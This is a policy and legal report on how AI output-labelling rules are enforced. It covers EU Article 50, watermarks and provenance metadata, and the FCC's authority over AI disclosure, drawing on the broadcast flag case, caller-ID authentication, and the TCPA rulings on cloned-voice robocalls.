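# Enforcing AI Output-Labelling Rules: Regulators, Compliance Monitoring and Jurisdiction

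## What a labelling rule requires and what an enforcer must find out

An output-labelling mandate is a legal duty to mark content that an AI system has produced, whether text, image, audio or video, so that people or software can recognise it later. Some mandates require a notice that anyone can read, others require a signal that only software can detect, and several require both. China, California and the European Union have all adopted such mandates. The EU's is Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on AI. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output in machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, fraud and manipulation at scale.

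Somebody then has to check that companies comply. A safety inspector can take one toy off the shelf and test it for lead, but that method works badly for AI output, partly because of how the marks work and what happens to a file after it leaves the company that made it.

### Three kinds of mark

A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" under a post, a spoken disclaimer, or the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on its AI images. People don't need a tool to read it, but they can usually crop it out.

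Provenance metadata is a record of where content came from, attached to the file. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. The provider signs the record cryptographically, so that any later tampering with it can be detected. The signature cannot prevent someone from removing the whole record, and ordinary pasted text has nowhere to carry one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that missing metadata would be suspicious only if everything carried it, including genuine photographs.

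A watermark is a signal inside the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a faint bias in a text model's choice of words. People do not notice it, but software called a detector can find it. Susser and colleagues describe watermarks and digital signatures as functional opposites, since a signature ought to break when someone alters the document, while a watermark ought to survive. To be that durable, a watermark usually has to hold much less information than metadata can.

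Signed metadata and watermarks have different weaknesses, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, calls for both on images, audio and video. For plain text, a watermark alone is enough. The Code encourages but does not require companies to offer users an optional visible label.

Lawmakers have often been less careful with the words. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 bills and laws, mostly American, from 2022 to the start of 2025. Five used the term "watermark" without defining it, and another required AI output to include a one-line disclaimer without specifying where. If a law requires an undefined "watermark", a company that prints a caption on its pictures and a company that hides a signal in the pixels can both say they have complied, and an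 inspector would need quite different equipment to check each.

### One image, from provider to platform

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 for a hyperrealistic picture or video of a person walking down the street. They posted the 17 resulting files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, wherever the platform accepted the format, for a total of 59 uploads. The picture from ChatGPT is a good example to follow.

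OpenAI marks ChatGPT's images in two ways but adds no visible label. C2PA metadata carries the details, and a watermark using Google's SynthID system is a fallback for when the metadata is lost.

The user in this experiment did not alter the file, but ordinary users often do. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, though the watermark may survive in the pixels. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that compression, cropping, screenshots and format conversions can all erase or weaken a signal. The user is also best placed to add a visible label, and platforms rely on this. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes how current labelling often starts with a box that the uploader ticks.

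After 24 hours, Instagram and X had labelled the ChatGPT picture as AI. TikTok had not, even though it lists C2PA metadata among the signals it reads. Across the whole experiment, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect. The sample was small, with one prompt and one file per format, so the percentages for any single platform mean little, but the platforms did fail to label some uploads.

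The researchers also downloaded their own posts again where they could. Most of the original signals had disappeared, and those that remained were the ones Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools check for. So someone else who saved the picture from TikTok and reposted it would probably pass on an image with no label, no readable metadata, and a watermark that only a specialised detector can find.

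### Who owes what

Three parties handled that picture, and the law treats them very differently. The EU's definitions are the most worked out.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider must build in the machine-readable mark, wherever it has its headquarters. A company that modifies somebody else's generator and sells it under a new brand also becomes a provider.

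A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. It must tell the audience, visibly or audibly, when it publishes a deepfake, meaning an AI-made image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would pass for authentic. A similar duty covers certain published texts on matters of public interest. A foreign company that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU is a deployer, but private individuals are not deployers. In the European Commission's example, someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media does not have to label them, although the provider of the tool still has to mark the file.

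A platform that only carries other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act does not let it require them to. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the systemic risks they create. It lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so but does not require it. Some companies are both providers and platforms. Google makes images with Gemini and distributes them on YouTube, and Meta has both an image generator and Instagram.

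The enforcement problem depends on which of these parties a law binds. Of the documents that Fábrega and colleagues collected, 26 put the duty on users of AI tools, most often in political advertising, and 14 put it on providers. Five of the seven that became law bind users. An unlabelled deepfake in an election advertisement is public, so rivals and journalists will complain about it. But anyone can break a rule for users, and Fábrega and colleagues note that such a rule vastly increases the number of people to track and raises questions about anonymity and free expression. A rule for providers binds few parties, but the public cannot see most breaches of it.

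### Why a breach is hard to see

Suppose an authority comes across a realistic picture with no mark it can find. A person may have taken it with a camera, or another company's tool may have made it. The suspected provider may have made and marked it, and a screenshot then removed the mark. Or that provider may have failed to mark it. Only in the last case has the provider broken the rule, and the authority cannot tell from the picture alone which case it is. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) makes the same point about text, noting that a detector tests for one provider's mark under one configuration and that a negative result does not establish that a human wrote the passage.

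An unmarked file may not prove a breach, even if it certainly came from the provider. Article 50 requires marking solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and some outputs cannot carry a watermark. For example, a chatbot asked for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one correct answer, so it cannot vary the wording to embed a signal. A breach therefore usually depends on how often the system fails to mark outputs it could have marked, or how often its marks are lost after edits they should survive.

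To measure a rate, an authority needs many samples whose origin it knows. It can open an account and generate them, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. Reading the marks is harder. Free software can check C2PA metadata, but platforms and screenshots strip that metadata away. A watermark usually depends on a secret key, and as *VOW* (2026) puts it, the mark "conveys nothing to a party that does not hold the key". In practice, a legal duty to make content detectable therefore becomes a duty to run a service that answers queries about it, and the company running the service is the one under examination.

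Companies have decent reasons to keep the detection key secret. With most current methods, anyone who holds it can also forge the watermark. Even a detector that only answers yes or no helps an attacker who can query it often enough to learn which edits defeat it. But secrecy also makes a company's claims hard to check. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, found that outsiders could not use the deployed system to test users' complaints about lost quality or most of the company's assurances. Settling some of the disputed points, such as whether the keys could identify individual customers, would require independent auditors with access that nobody has yet.

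The European Commission's Code partly addresses this. Signatories promise regulators and independent researchers free, unlimited use of their detectors. They also promise to give authorities their compliance documents and access to the marking system on reasoned request. With that access, an authority could run a blind test on a mix of newly generated files, edited copies and ordinary photographs, and count the errors. The test would expose a detector that misses a great deal or flags everything. It would not show whether the company marks output the authority never sampled, such as what it sells to business customers through a separate channel. To check that, an enforcer needs the company's internal records or staff who will talk.

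### Four questions for any labelling rule

How far an authority can enforce a given mandate depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who is covered? A law may name providers, deployers, platforms or some mixture, and may exempt small companies, private persons or certain kinds of content.
2. Who enforces? The body needs legal power over those particular companies and people able to test what they produce. An agency can have one without the other.
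3. What evidence can the enforcer get? It may have only public samples, or also the company's documents, its detector and its internal logs.
4. Whom can the rule not reach? Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the obvious case, because a person who runs one at home can simply leave the watermark out. Foreign providers with no local business are another, along with people who strip marks on purpose.

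A law that covers only the biggest companies gives its enforcer a short list of well-documented companies to monitor, but it leaves more generators whose output nobody has to label.

### Marking outputs and reporting on models

A labelling rule covers an AI system's output. Other rules require developers to report how they trained the underlying model, which dangerous tasks it can perform, how they tested it, and what went wrong after release. People easily confuse the two because both are called transparency rules and tend to apply to the same companies. But a developer can comply with either kind of rule while breaking the other. For example, it could watermark every image its model produces and still conceal that the model can help someone build a weapon.

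EU law separates rules on labelling outputs from rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission states that Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or an image generator, and does not explicitly apply to the general-purpose models on which companies build them. Those models have their own chapter of duties. Anyone can collect outputs that circulate in public, but an authority has to demand information about training from the developer or inspect the developer to get it. The two kinds of rule overlap in one place. A developer can build the watermark into the model so that applications built on it inherit the mark, and for the most powerful models the Commission regards this as a possible part of the developer's separate duty to limit systemic risks.

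Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, matter to both kinds of rule. They matter to labelling rules because their models generate so much content. Google's SynthID had marked more than ten billion items by the time *VOW* appeared, and *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that the watermark covers all of the company's AI-generated imagery. OpenAI puts the same watermark in its pictures, and Anthropic adapted the text version for Claude. A rule that binds a few providers therefore reaches a large share of what people generate, but a serious flaw in one family of watermarks would now affect several of those providers at once.

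The other reason is that these companies train their models, and do much of the work of running them, in a small number of very large data centres. Each stands on some country's territory and draws power from its grid, so that country's government has something to inspect. Such inspections are mainly useful for enforcing rules about models. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre, or measured the computation used in a training run, would not learn whether the images produced there carry a watermark.

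## Two FCC metadata rules: the broadcast flag and caller ID authentication

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, telephone and cable services, has twice ordered an industry to build its equipment around a small piece of machine-readable data. In 2003 it ordered manufacturers to make digital television receivers obey a copy-protection code in the broadcast signal, and in 2020 it ordered telephone companies to sign the caller's number digitally. A federal appeals court struck down the television rule eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply, but the telephone rule is still in force. Congress had passed a law telling the FCC to make the telephone rule, but no such law for television receivers. An FCC order on AI metadata would also depend on whether Congress had passed such a law.

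### A copy-protection code in the television signal

In the early 2000s, American television was moving from analogue to digital transmission, and film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would record programmes and share perfect copies online. They told the FCC that without some protection the most valuable programmes would move from free television to pay channels. The FCC conceded that mass copying was not imminent, but it wanted to act early. Even in 2007, the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* estimated that an hour of high-definition programming could take 10 to 15 hours to download.

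The broadcast flag, a short code that a broadcaster could insert into its digital stream, grew out of talks between content companies, electronics makers and computer firms. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) required every device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including computers and video recorders as well as television sets, to recognise the flag and limit redistribution of the programme. Broadcasters did not have to use the flag, so the whole burden fell on equipment makers.

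The FCC preferred the flag to encryption at the transmitter, which it thought would cost too much and take too long, and it accepted that some content would escape protection. Manufacturers had to make the protection hard to defeat, but only for an ordinary user with generally available tools. Sets made before the deadline would ignore the flag.

The FCC relied on paperwork to enforce the broadcast flag rule. A company that made or imported the tuner component had to collect a written commitment from each buyer either to build the part into a compliant device or to sell it only to others who had made the same commitment. An inspector could also have bought a television, fed it a flagged programme and tried to send the recording to someone else. These methods offered far better evidence than an enforcer can get from an unmarked picture of unknown origin. The rule failed for a reason unrelated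 to evidence.

### Why the court struck the flag down

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, gives it express power over telephone companies (Title II), broadcasting and other uses of radio (Title III) and cable television (Title VI). For the broadcast flag, the FCC relied instead on ancillary authority, a limited power to regulate matters that the Act does not name when doing so serves a duty that the Act does name. The textual basis for this power is section 4(i), which lets the FCC make rules "necessary in the execution of its functions".

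The Supreme Court accepted this idea in 1968. Early cable companies picked up broadcast signals and passed them on by wire. The Act did not mention these companies, but the Court let the FCC restrict them to protect the local television stations it did regulate. In 1979 the Court set a limit. The FCC had required cable companies to open channels to the public, which amounted to treating them as common carriers, companies that must serve all comers. The Court held that because the Act forbids the FCC to treat broadcasters as common carriers, the FCC could not treat cable companies that way as a means of regulating broadcasting.

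The D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005) applied a two-part test drawn from these cases. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. The FCC may use ancillary authority only when it meets both conditions:

1. The subject of the rule falls within the FCC's general grant of jurisdiction under Title I of the Act, which covers interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio.
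2. The rule is reasonably ancillary to the effective performance of responsibilities that the statute gives the FCC.

So there must be a communication, and there must be a duty.

Nine groups representing libraries and consumers brought the case. To show that the flag would harm someone, they cited a librarian at North Carolina State University whose library helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for distance students. Nobody disputed that this use was lawful, and the flag would probably have blocked it.

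The FCC based its argument on the text of the Act, which defines wire and radio communication to include the "apparatus" and "services" that are "incidental to" a transmission. Because a television receiver is apparatus, the FCC claimed jurisdiction over receivers even when they were not receiving anything.

The court called this reading "completely implausible". A receiver falls under Title I only while it is receiving. The flag was not needed to make the broadcast, did not change whether a set could pick it up, and had no effect until the broadcast was over. The order failed the first condition because it regulated what people did with their equipment after the communication had ended, and the court described the rules as "ancillary to nothing".

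Two statutes supported the conclusion. In 1962 Congress let the FCC require televisions to adequately receive all broadcast channels, and in 1982 it let the FCC set standards so that home electronics could withstand radio interference. Neither law would have made much sense if the FCC already had general power over receivers.

The judges also relied on a case in which Chicago residents had asked the FCC to halt construction of the Sears Tower because it would cause ghost images on their television screens. The FCC said it had no jurisdiction, and in 1972 another appeals court agreed, holding that an activity does not come under the FCC merely because it affects communications. Anyone who wants the FCC to regulate AI because synthetic content is degrading the internet has to overcome that holding.

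The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the flag conflicted with copyright law or was sensible policy, so Congress could have revived it with a short statute. Senator Ted Stevens tried in 2006 with provisions in two bills, but neither became law. The FCC (2011) deleted the flag rules as obsolete, along with the fairness doctrine.

### Three later rulings

The flag failed because no communication was under way when it took effect. The D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010) did involve a communication. In 2007 subscribers discovered that Comcast, a cable company, was interfering with their file-sharing software. The FCC ruled that this broke federal policy and ordered the company to disclose how it managed traffic. Comcast conceded that internet service is communication by wire, so the court had to decide whether the order helped the FCC carry out a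 duty. The FCC relied mainly on passages in which Congress had declared general policies for the internet, but the court held that a statement of policy does not by itself create a duty. The court also found that none of the operative provisions the FCC cited supported the order. Since then, the FCC has had to name a specific provision that its rule would help it carry out.

The second change is in who interprets the statute. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The D.C. Circuit therefore upheld both the FCC's 2015 internet rules, which treated access providers as common carriers, and the opposite position the agency took under a new administration. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

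*Loper Bright* matters less for ancillary authority, because the court in the flag case had already refused to defer to the FCC on the ground that Congress had delegated no power over the subject. It does close off a different route, in which the FCC would read a defined term in the Act broadly enough to cover an AI service.

The Sixth Circuit then settled the meaning of the most important of those terms in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The Act separates a "telecommunications service" from an "information service". Telecommunications means transmitting information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for "generating" information, or for obtaining, storing, altering or retrieving it, "via telecommunications". Only providers of telecommunications services are subject to the heavy regulation that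 applies to common carriers. The court held that companies selling internet access offer an information service, and it struck down the FCC's 2024 attempt to classify them otherwise. An earlier panel in the same case had gone further, suggesting that the FCC probably needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of this size.

If an internet provider does not count as a mere carrier of messages, a chatbot that writes them certainly doesn't. The list of things an information service does begins with "generating".

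### How a phone call gets its signature

Caller ID was easy to fake. Internet telephone software let callers enter almost any number, and fraudsters used numbers that looked local or belonged to a bank. Engineers responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards that let telephone companies vouch for a number cryptographically. In December 2019 Congress passed the Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence (TRACED) Act, which gave the FCC 18 months to require voice providers to use STIR/SHAKEN on the parts of their networks that run on internet protocol. The FCC adopted the rule in March 2020, and large providers had to comply by the end of June 2021.

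The originating provider, the company whose customer places the call, first checks what it knows about the customer and the number. It then creates a record containing the calling number, the called number, the time and a grade for its confidence, and signs the record with a private key. The signed record travels with the message that sets up the call. The recipient's telephone company looks up the signer's public certificate and checks that the signature is valid and matches the call. It can use the result to show a "verified" mark, warn of likely spam or help decide whether to block the call.

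The grade is called an attestation, and it has three levels:

- A, or full attestation: the provider knows the customer and has established that the customer may use this number.
- B, or partial attestation: the provider knows the customer but has not established a right to the number.
- C, or gateway attestation: the provider knows only where the call entered its network, as often happens with calls from abroad.

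This is provenance metadata, and it works much like the signed records that some AI companies attach to images. It serves enforcers better than a watermark, whose detection key usually stays with the provider, because any telephone company can verify a call's signature with public information, and a valid signature identifies the company that signed the call. When a call has no useful signature, evidence can come from a private industry group that the TRACED Act had the FCC register to trace suspicious calls. The group asks each company in the chain which company handed it the call, and works backwards to the source.

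### Where the signatures fall short

Older telephone switches cannot carry the signed record. If any company along the route still uses them, the call arrives without it, much as a screenshot drops an image's metadata. Congress anticipated the problem and told the FCC to find a solution for older networks. Seven years after the Act, that work is unfinished. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, still lists the caller authentication proceeding among its long-term actions.

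A worse weakness is that the company signing a call also chooses its rating. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official. Lingo Telecom, the company that put them on the network, had signed them with an A rating, so the signatures worked as designed but contained false information. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

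Even an accurate A attestation can accompany a fraudulent call, because it covers the caller's right to use the number and not what the caller says. A fraudster who rents a real number from a provider is entitled to use it, so the provider can truthfully give the call full attestation.

### The database and the threat of disconnection

The FCC's strongest sanction against bad providers is to remove them from its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every voice provider must register in the database, certify whether it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN, and describe what it does to keep illegal robocalls off its network. Since September 2021, other telephone companies have had to refuse calls that come directly from a provider missing from the database. A company that the FCC removes can no longer deliver its customers' calls to the rest of the country, which usually puts a small wholesaler of phone traffic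 out of business. The FCC does not have to monitor the company's lines, because other carriers enforce the removal by refusing its calls.

For some years, companies could easily get into the database. They filled in the form themselves, and some uploaded documents that contained no plan at all. In December 2024 the FCC threatened to remove 2,411 companies over defective filings, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200. Providers must now recertify every year, and the FCC has set a base fine of $10,000 for false or inaccurate information. Illegal robocalls still number in the billions each month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, which reports that 49 attorneys general have sent the FCC suggestions for improving the database.

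A caller in another country may be out of reach of any American court, but its calls have to enter the United States through a company that wants to stay in the database, and the FCC can regulate that company.

### What an FCC fine is worth

The FCC can also impose fines, which the Communications Act calls forfeitures. In 2024 it issued forfeiture orders totalling about $196 million against AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid, then argued in court that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial first. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1, for reasons explained in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

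The FCC won because its fines were weaker than the carriers had assumed. A forfeiture order does not oblige anyone to pay. If the company refuses, the FCC must refer the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue. The company can have a jury at that trial, and the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until the government wins, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026), the Court sees the orders as mere statements of the FCC's position.

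So the FCC keeps its procedure, but a well-funded company now has less reason to pay when the agency demands it. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay and wait to be sued, although litigation and bad publicity would still cost them money. The Justice Department, which has its own priorities, now decides whether to sue.

AI developers would have a further advantage because most hold no FCC licence. The FCC generally has to issue a formal warning to an unlicensed company first, and can fine it only if the conduct then continues. Before adjustments for inflation, the statutory maximum for companies outside the regulated categories is $10,000 per violation or per day, up to $75,000 for a single continuing violation, which would be negligible for a frontier developer.

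### Could the FCC order AI developers to attach metadata?

Executive Order 14365 directed the FCC in December 2025 to consider a disclosure standard for AI models, so the agency could conceivably order every large AI developer to attach signed provenance metadata to the images, audio and video its systems produce. Such an order would be technically similar to STIR/SHAKEN, but legally it would resemble the broadcast flag, because the FCC would have to find the power in statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

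Two policy groups have reviewed the candidates and concluded that the FCC has no authority over AI. They were considering whether the FCC could override state AI laws, but their analysis also applies here because an agency can displace state rules only where it has power to regulate. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* comes from Public Knowledge, the advocacy group whose complaint to the FCC helped start the Comcast case. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Dunstan, Szóka and Jung, 2025) comes from a think tank that wants Congress to override state AI laws and so has reason to welcome a broad reading of the FCC's powers.

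An FCC claim of authority over AI labels would most naturally start with the agency's ancillary authority under Title I. When a user in Ohio asks a server in Oregon for a picture, the picture travels across state lines by wire. Comcast conceded that its internet access service was interstate communication by wire. The FCC could also argue that metadata accompanies the transmission itself, which is a real difference from the 2005 case, where the broadcast flag took effect only after the transmission.

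The fact that AI output is often sent over a network probably isn't enough to give the FCC authority over its labelling. The developer's software writes the metadata into the file when it creates the picture, before any transmission, and a model running on the user's own laptop need not transmit anything. Public Knowledge reads the broadcast flag decision as denying the FCC authority over what happens before a transmission as well as after it. The court ruled only on what happens afterwards, but its reasoning, that Title I covers equipment only while it is engaged in communication, applies to both. Dunstan and colleagues compare AI services to Netflix, which sends its content over the network and belongs to a class of companies the FCC has long declined to regulate. They add that the Department of Transportation cannot regulate farming just because vegetables travel by road.

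Even if a court accepted that generating a picture on request is part of a communication, the FCC would still have to identify the statutory duty that the order serves. After *Comcast*, general statements about a healthy internet are not enough, and the Act does not make the FCC responsible for the authenticity of pictures.

The FCC would have difficulty using Title II to require labels on AI output. Section 201(b) forbids "unjust and unreasonable" practices and lets the FCC make rules under it. The FCC could argue that an AI assistant that phones a restaurant or rewrites a text before sending it is doing part of a telephone company's job, and that passing off synthetic speech as human is an unreasonable practice. But section 201(b) applies to common carriers, and the definition of telecommunications excludes services that change a message's content, as an assistant does when it composes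 or rewrites one. Before 2024 the FCC might have asked courts to defer to a creative reading of the statute. After *Loper Bright* and the Sixth Circuit's ruling, it would have to persuade judges that its reading is the best one.

Public Knowledge goes further, arguing that an information service must reach the user "via telecommunications", so if internet access is no longer telecommunications, AI delivered over it isn't even an information service. The argument is clever but doubtful, because an internet provider's service still runs over underlying transmission lines, and arguably so does a chatbot reached through it. The FCC has the same problem whether or not the argument succeeds.

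Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has pointed to section 253 of the Act, which lets the agency act against state and local rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. Whatever its effect on state laws, section 253 is no basis for a metadata order, because it restricts states and places no duty on companies.

The FCC also has power over hardware. Phones and computers emit radio energy, so they must meet FCC technical standards before sale, and some now run image generators locally. The agency could try to make metadata support a condition of approval. Unlike any other legal basis, this would reach open models running on a user's own device. But section 302, the relevant provision, is about interference. The D.C. Circuit cited that section in 2005 as proof that Congress gives the FCC power over consumer electronics in narrow, specific grants. An order using it to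 control what a device writes into an image file would make almost exactly the same mistake as the broadcast flag order.

Broadcasters are a better target, because section 303 gives the FCC wide power over holders of radio licences. It could try to require television stations to disclose AI-made material that they air, as it proposed in 2024 for political advertisements. Such a rule would cover only deployers that hold a licence. It would also be open to legal challenge, because in 2002 the D.C. Circuit set aside an FCC rule that made broadcasters add spoken descriptions of the action for blind viewers, holding that the general provisions of Title I do not extend to programme content. A compelled label would raise free-speech objections too.

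A provision from 1996, now section 1302, tells the FCC to encourage the spread of advanced telecommunications to all Americans. The argument for basing a metadata rule on it is that people who cannot trust what they see online use the internet less, and lower demand slows investment in networks, so the rule would speed up deployment. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning in 2014, when it agreed that the provision gave the FCC some regulatory power over internet access providers. However, the FCC decided in 2018 that section 1302 is only a statement of policy, and that decision stands. The FCC could change its position again, but it would then have to persuade a court, without any deference, that labelling AI images helps to expand networks.

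The telephone laws give the FCC firm authority for part of the job. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial voice, and the TRACED Act directs the FCC to have calls authenticated. An order requiring telephone companies to add a field for AI-generated speech to the signed record would serve duties that Congress imposed, so it would probably survive a court challenge. The FCC could also try to bind the developer directly, by arguing that a voice model speaking live on a call is engaged in communication at that moment, unlike a television playing back a recording. That argument is untested, and courts have been cautious with ancillary authority even on subjects that clearly fall under Title I. In any case, the order would cover telephone calls but not fake photographs on social networks.

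None of these provisions supports the order as described, and only Congress can fix this defect. The TRACED Act is a workable model because it specifies the technology, the companies that must use it and the deadline, and deals separately with networks that cannot carry the signature.

The caller ID penalty would be much harder to copy for AI labels. A telephone call reaches its recipient only if other regulated companies carry it, so the FCC can make them refuse, but a picture can circulate without their cooperation. Congress could tell platforms to reject images that lack a valid signature, but they would then have to reject most genuine photographs, which have no signature either.

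## The FCC and artificial intelligence since 2024

The FCC began with the telephone laws, which give it its firmest authority over AI. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, it announced a unanimous ruling that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Since then it has proposed two disclosure rules for AI and adopted neither. It has also asked whether it could override state AI laws, and President Trump has told it to consider a national reporting standard for AI models.

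### Cloned voices and the robocall law

The TCPA bars most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed in advance. The FCC acted through a declaratory ruling, which states what an existing law already covers, so it did not need to write a new rule and the ruling took effect at once. Calls in a cloned voice need the recipient's consent, except in emergencies and for a limited number of political and charity calls to landlines. The message must begin by naming whoever is responsible for it. The FCC can fine violators, state attorneys general can sue them, and recipients can claim $500 per call, which a court may triple if the violation was wilful.

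The rule requires consent rather than labelling, so a caller who has consent may use a cloned voice without disclosing that it is synthetic. It binds the person who places the call, the deployer in AI terminology, but not the company that sells the voice-cloning software.

Evidence is easier to get for calls than for images, because the recipient hears the call and telephone companies can trace it. An enforcer usually doesn't have to prove that AI made the voice, because a recorded message needs consent whether a person or a machine spoke it. The ruling therefore matters most for AI agents that hold live conversations. Those calls use no recording, so without the ruling the caller could argue that the law does not apply.

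The best-known penalty is the $6 million fine the FCC issued in September 2024 to Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls. The FCC fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 because the calls displayed somebody else's number, so the penalty did not depend on the cloned voice.

The ruling also carries less weight in court than when the FCC issued it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in TCPA lawsuits do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act. Most judges would probably still agree with the FCC that a computer-generated voice is artificial.

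In August 2026 a conservative group asked the FCC to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices, before the November midterm elections. Scripps News reported the request on 7 October in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Two weeks later the FCC said it did not intend to propose the change before the elections, according to Cole's *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules* (2026).

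### Disclosing AI on the air and on the phone

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a labelling rule for political advertisements. A broadcaster, cable company or satellite operator selling airtime would have had to ask the buyer whether the advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, the seller would have had to disclose this on air and in its public file on political advertising. The proposal covered advertisements about issues as well as candidates. For broadcasters, the FCC relied mainly on its Title III power to make licence holders serve the public interest. Stations would have depended on the advertiser's word, since the FCC did not propose that they test the footage.

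The vote was 3–2. Brendan Carr, then one of two Republican commissioners, dissented and called the plan unlawful and misguided. He objected that new rules would probably arrive after early voting had begun. He also pointed out that an advertisement would carry a government disclaimer on television but not on a streaming service or social network, where the FCC has no comparable power. This second objection would apply in any year. Viewers used to seeing the disclaimer on television might reasonably conclude that an unlabelled advertisement online was genuine.

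In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which polices campaign finance, declined to write AI rules and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The FCC did not finish its rule before the election, and Carr became chairman in January 2025. The FCC's August 2026 regulatory agenda lists ten media proceedings but not the advertising proposal. The published version includes only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses, so the omission does not prove that the FCC has formally withdrawn the proposal.

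The second proposal, from August 2024, concerned phone calls and texts. It would have required callers to say, when asking for consent, that the consent covered AI-generated calls, and to disclose any AI voice at the start of each call. The FCC proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice on the phone. It also asked about software that listens to a call and warns the recipient of a likely scam, which raises privacy questions.

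This was the legally safer of the two proposals. The TCPA already directs the FCC to set standards for artificial-voice messages and requires those messages to identify the caller, so adding a sentence about AI would be a modest extension. The August 2026 agenda still lists the proceeding, but as a long-term action, a category federal agencies use for matters on which they don't expect to act in the next twelve months.

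### Paragraph 53 and the states

Under Carr, the FCC turned its attention to state and local AI rules. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its work under the Communications Act. On 30 September the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wired networks, mostly slow permits and high fees. In paragraph 53 it asked whether "state or local laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" might also be obstacles.

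An inquiry only gathers information, but the FCC also suggested that it could declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with section 253 of the Communications Act.

Industry groups supported the proposed preemption. *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, reports that INCOMPAS, an association of telecommunications companies, called it targeted because it would not regulate AI models in general. INCOMPAS wanted the FCC to look at state limits on using AI to manage networks, prevent fraud and automate permits. The US Chamber of Commerce gave similar examples, such as networks that detect and repair their own faults.

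These are reasonable concerns about how telephone companies run their networks. If a state barred carriers from using software that detects scam calls, the carriers might have a real complaint under section 253. The same argument does not give the FCC authority over a state law that requires an image generator to watermark its pictures, because the watermark does not affect anyone's ability to offer telephone service.

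Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied in December 2025. Twenty-one were Democrats and two, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans. Their filing, *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025), published by the California Attorney General, first notes that neither the FCC nor the groups supporting it had defined AI. It argues that because AI is a kind of software found almost everywhere, power over every state rule on its use would let the FCC stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations.

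The attorneys general then made three arguments about the statute:

- Section 253 protects telecommunications services. AI is an information service, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it also lacks power to preempt.
- A state law has to actually prohibit a telecommunications service or materially inhibit competition in it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2008 that a mere possibility is not enough.
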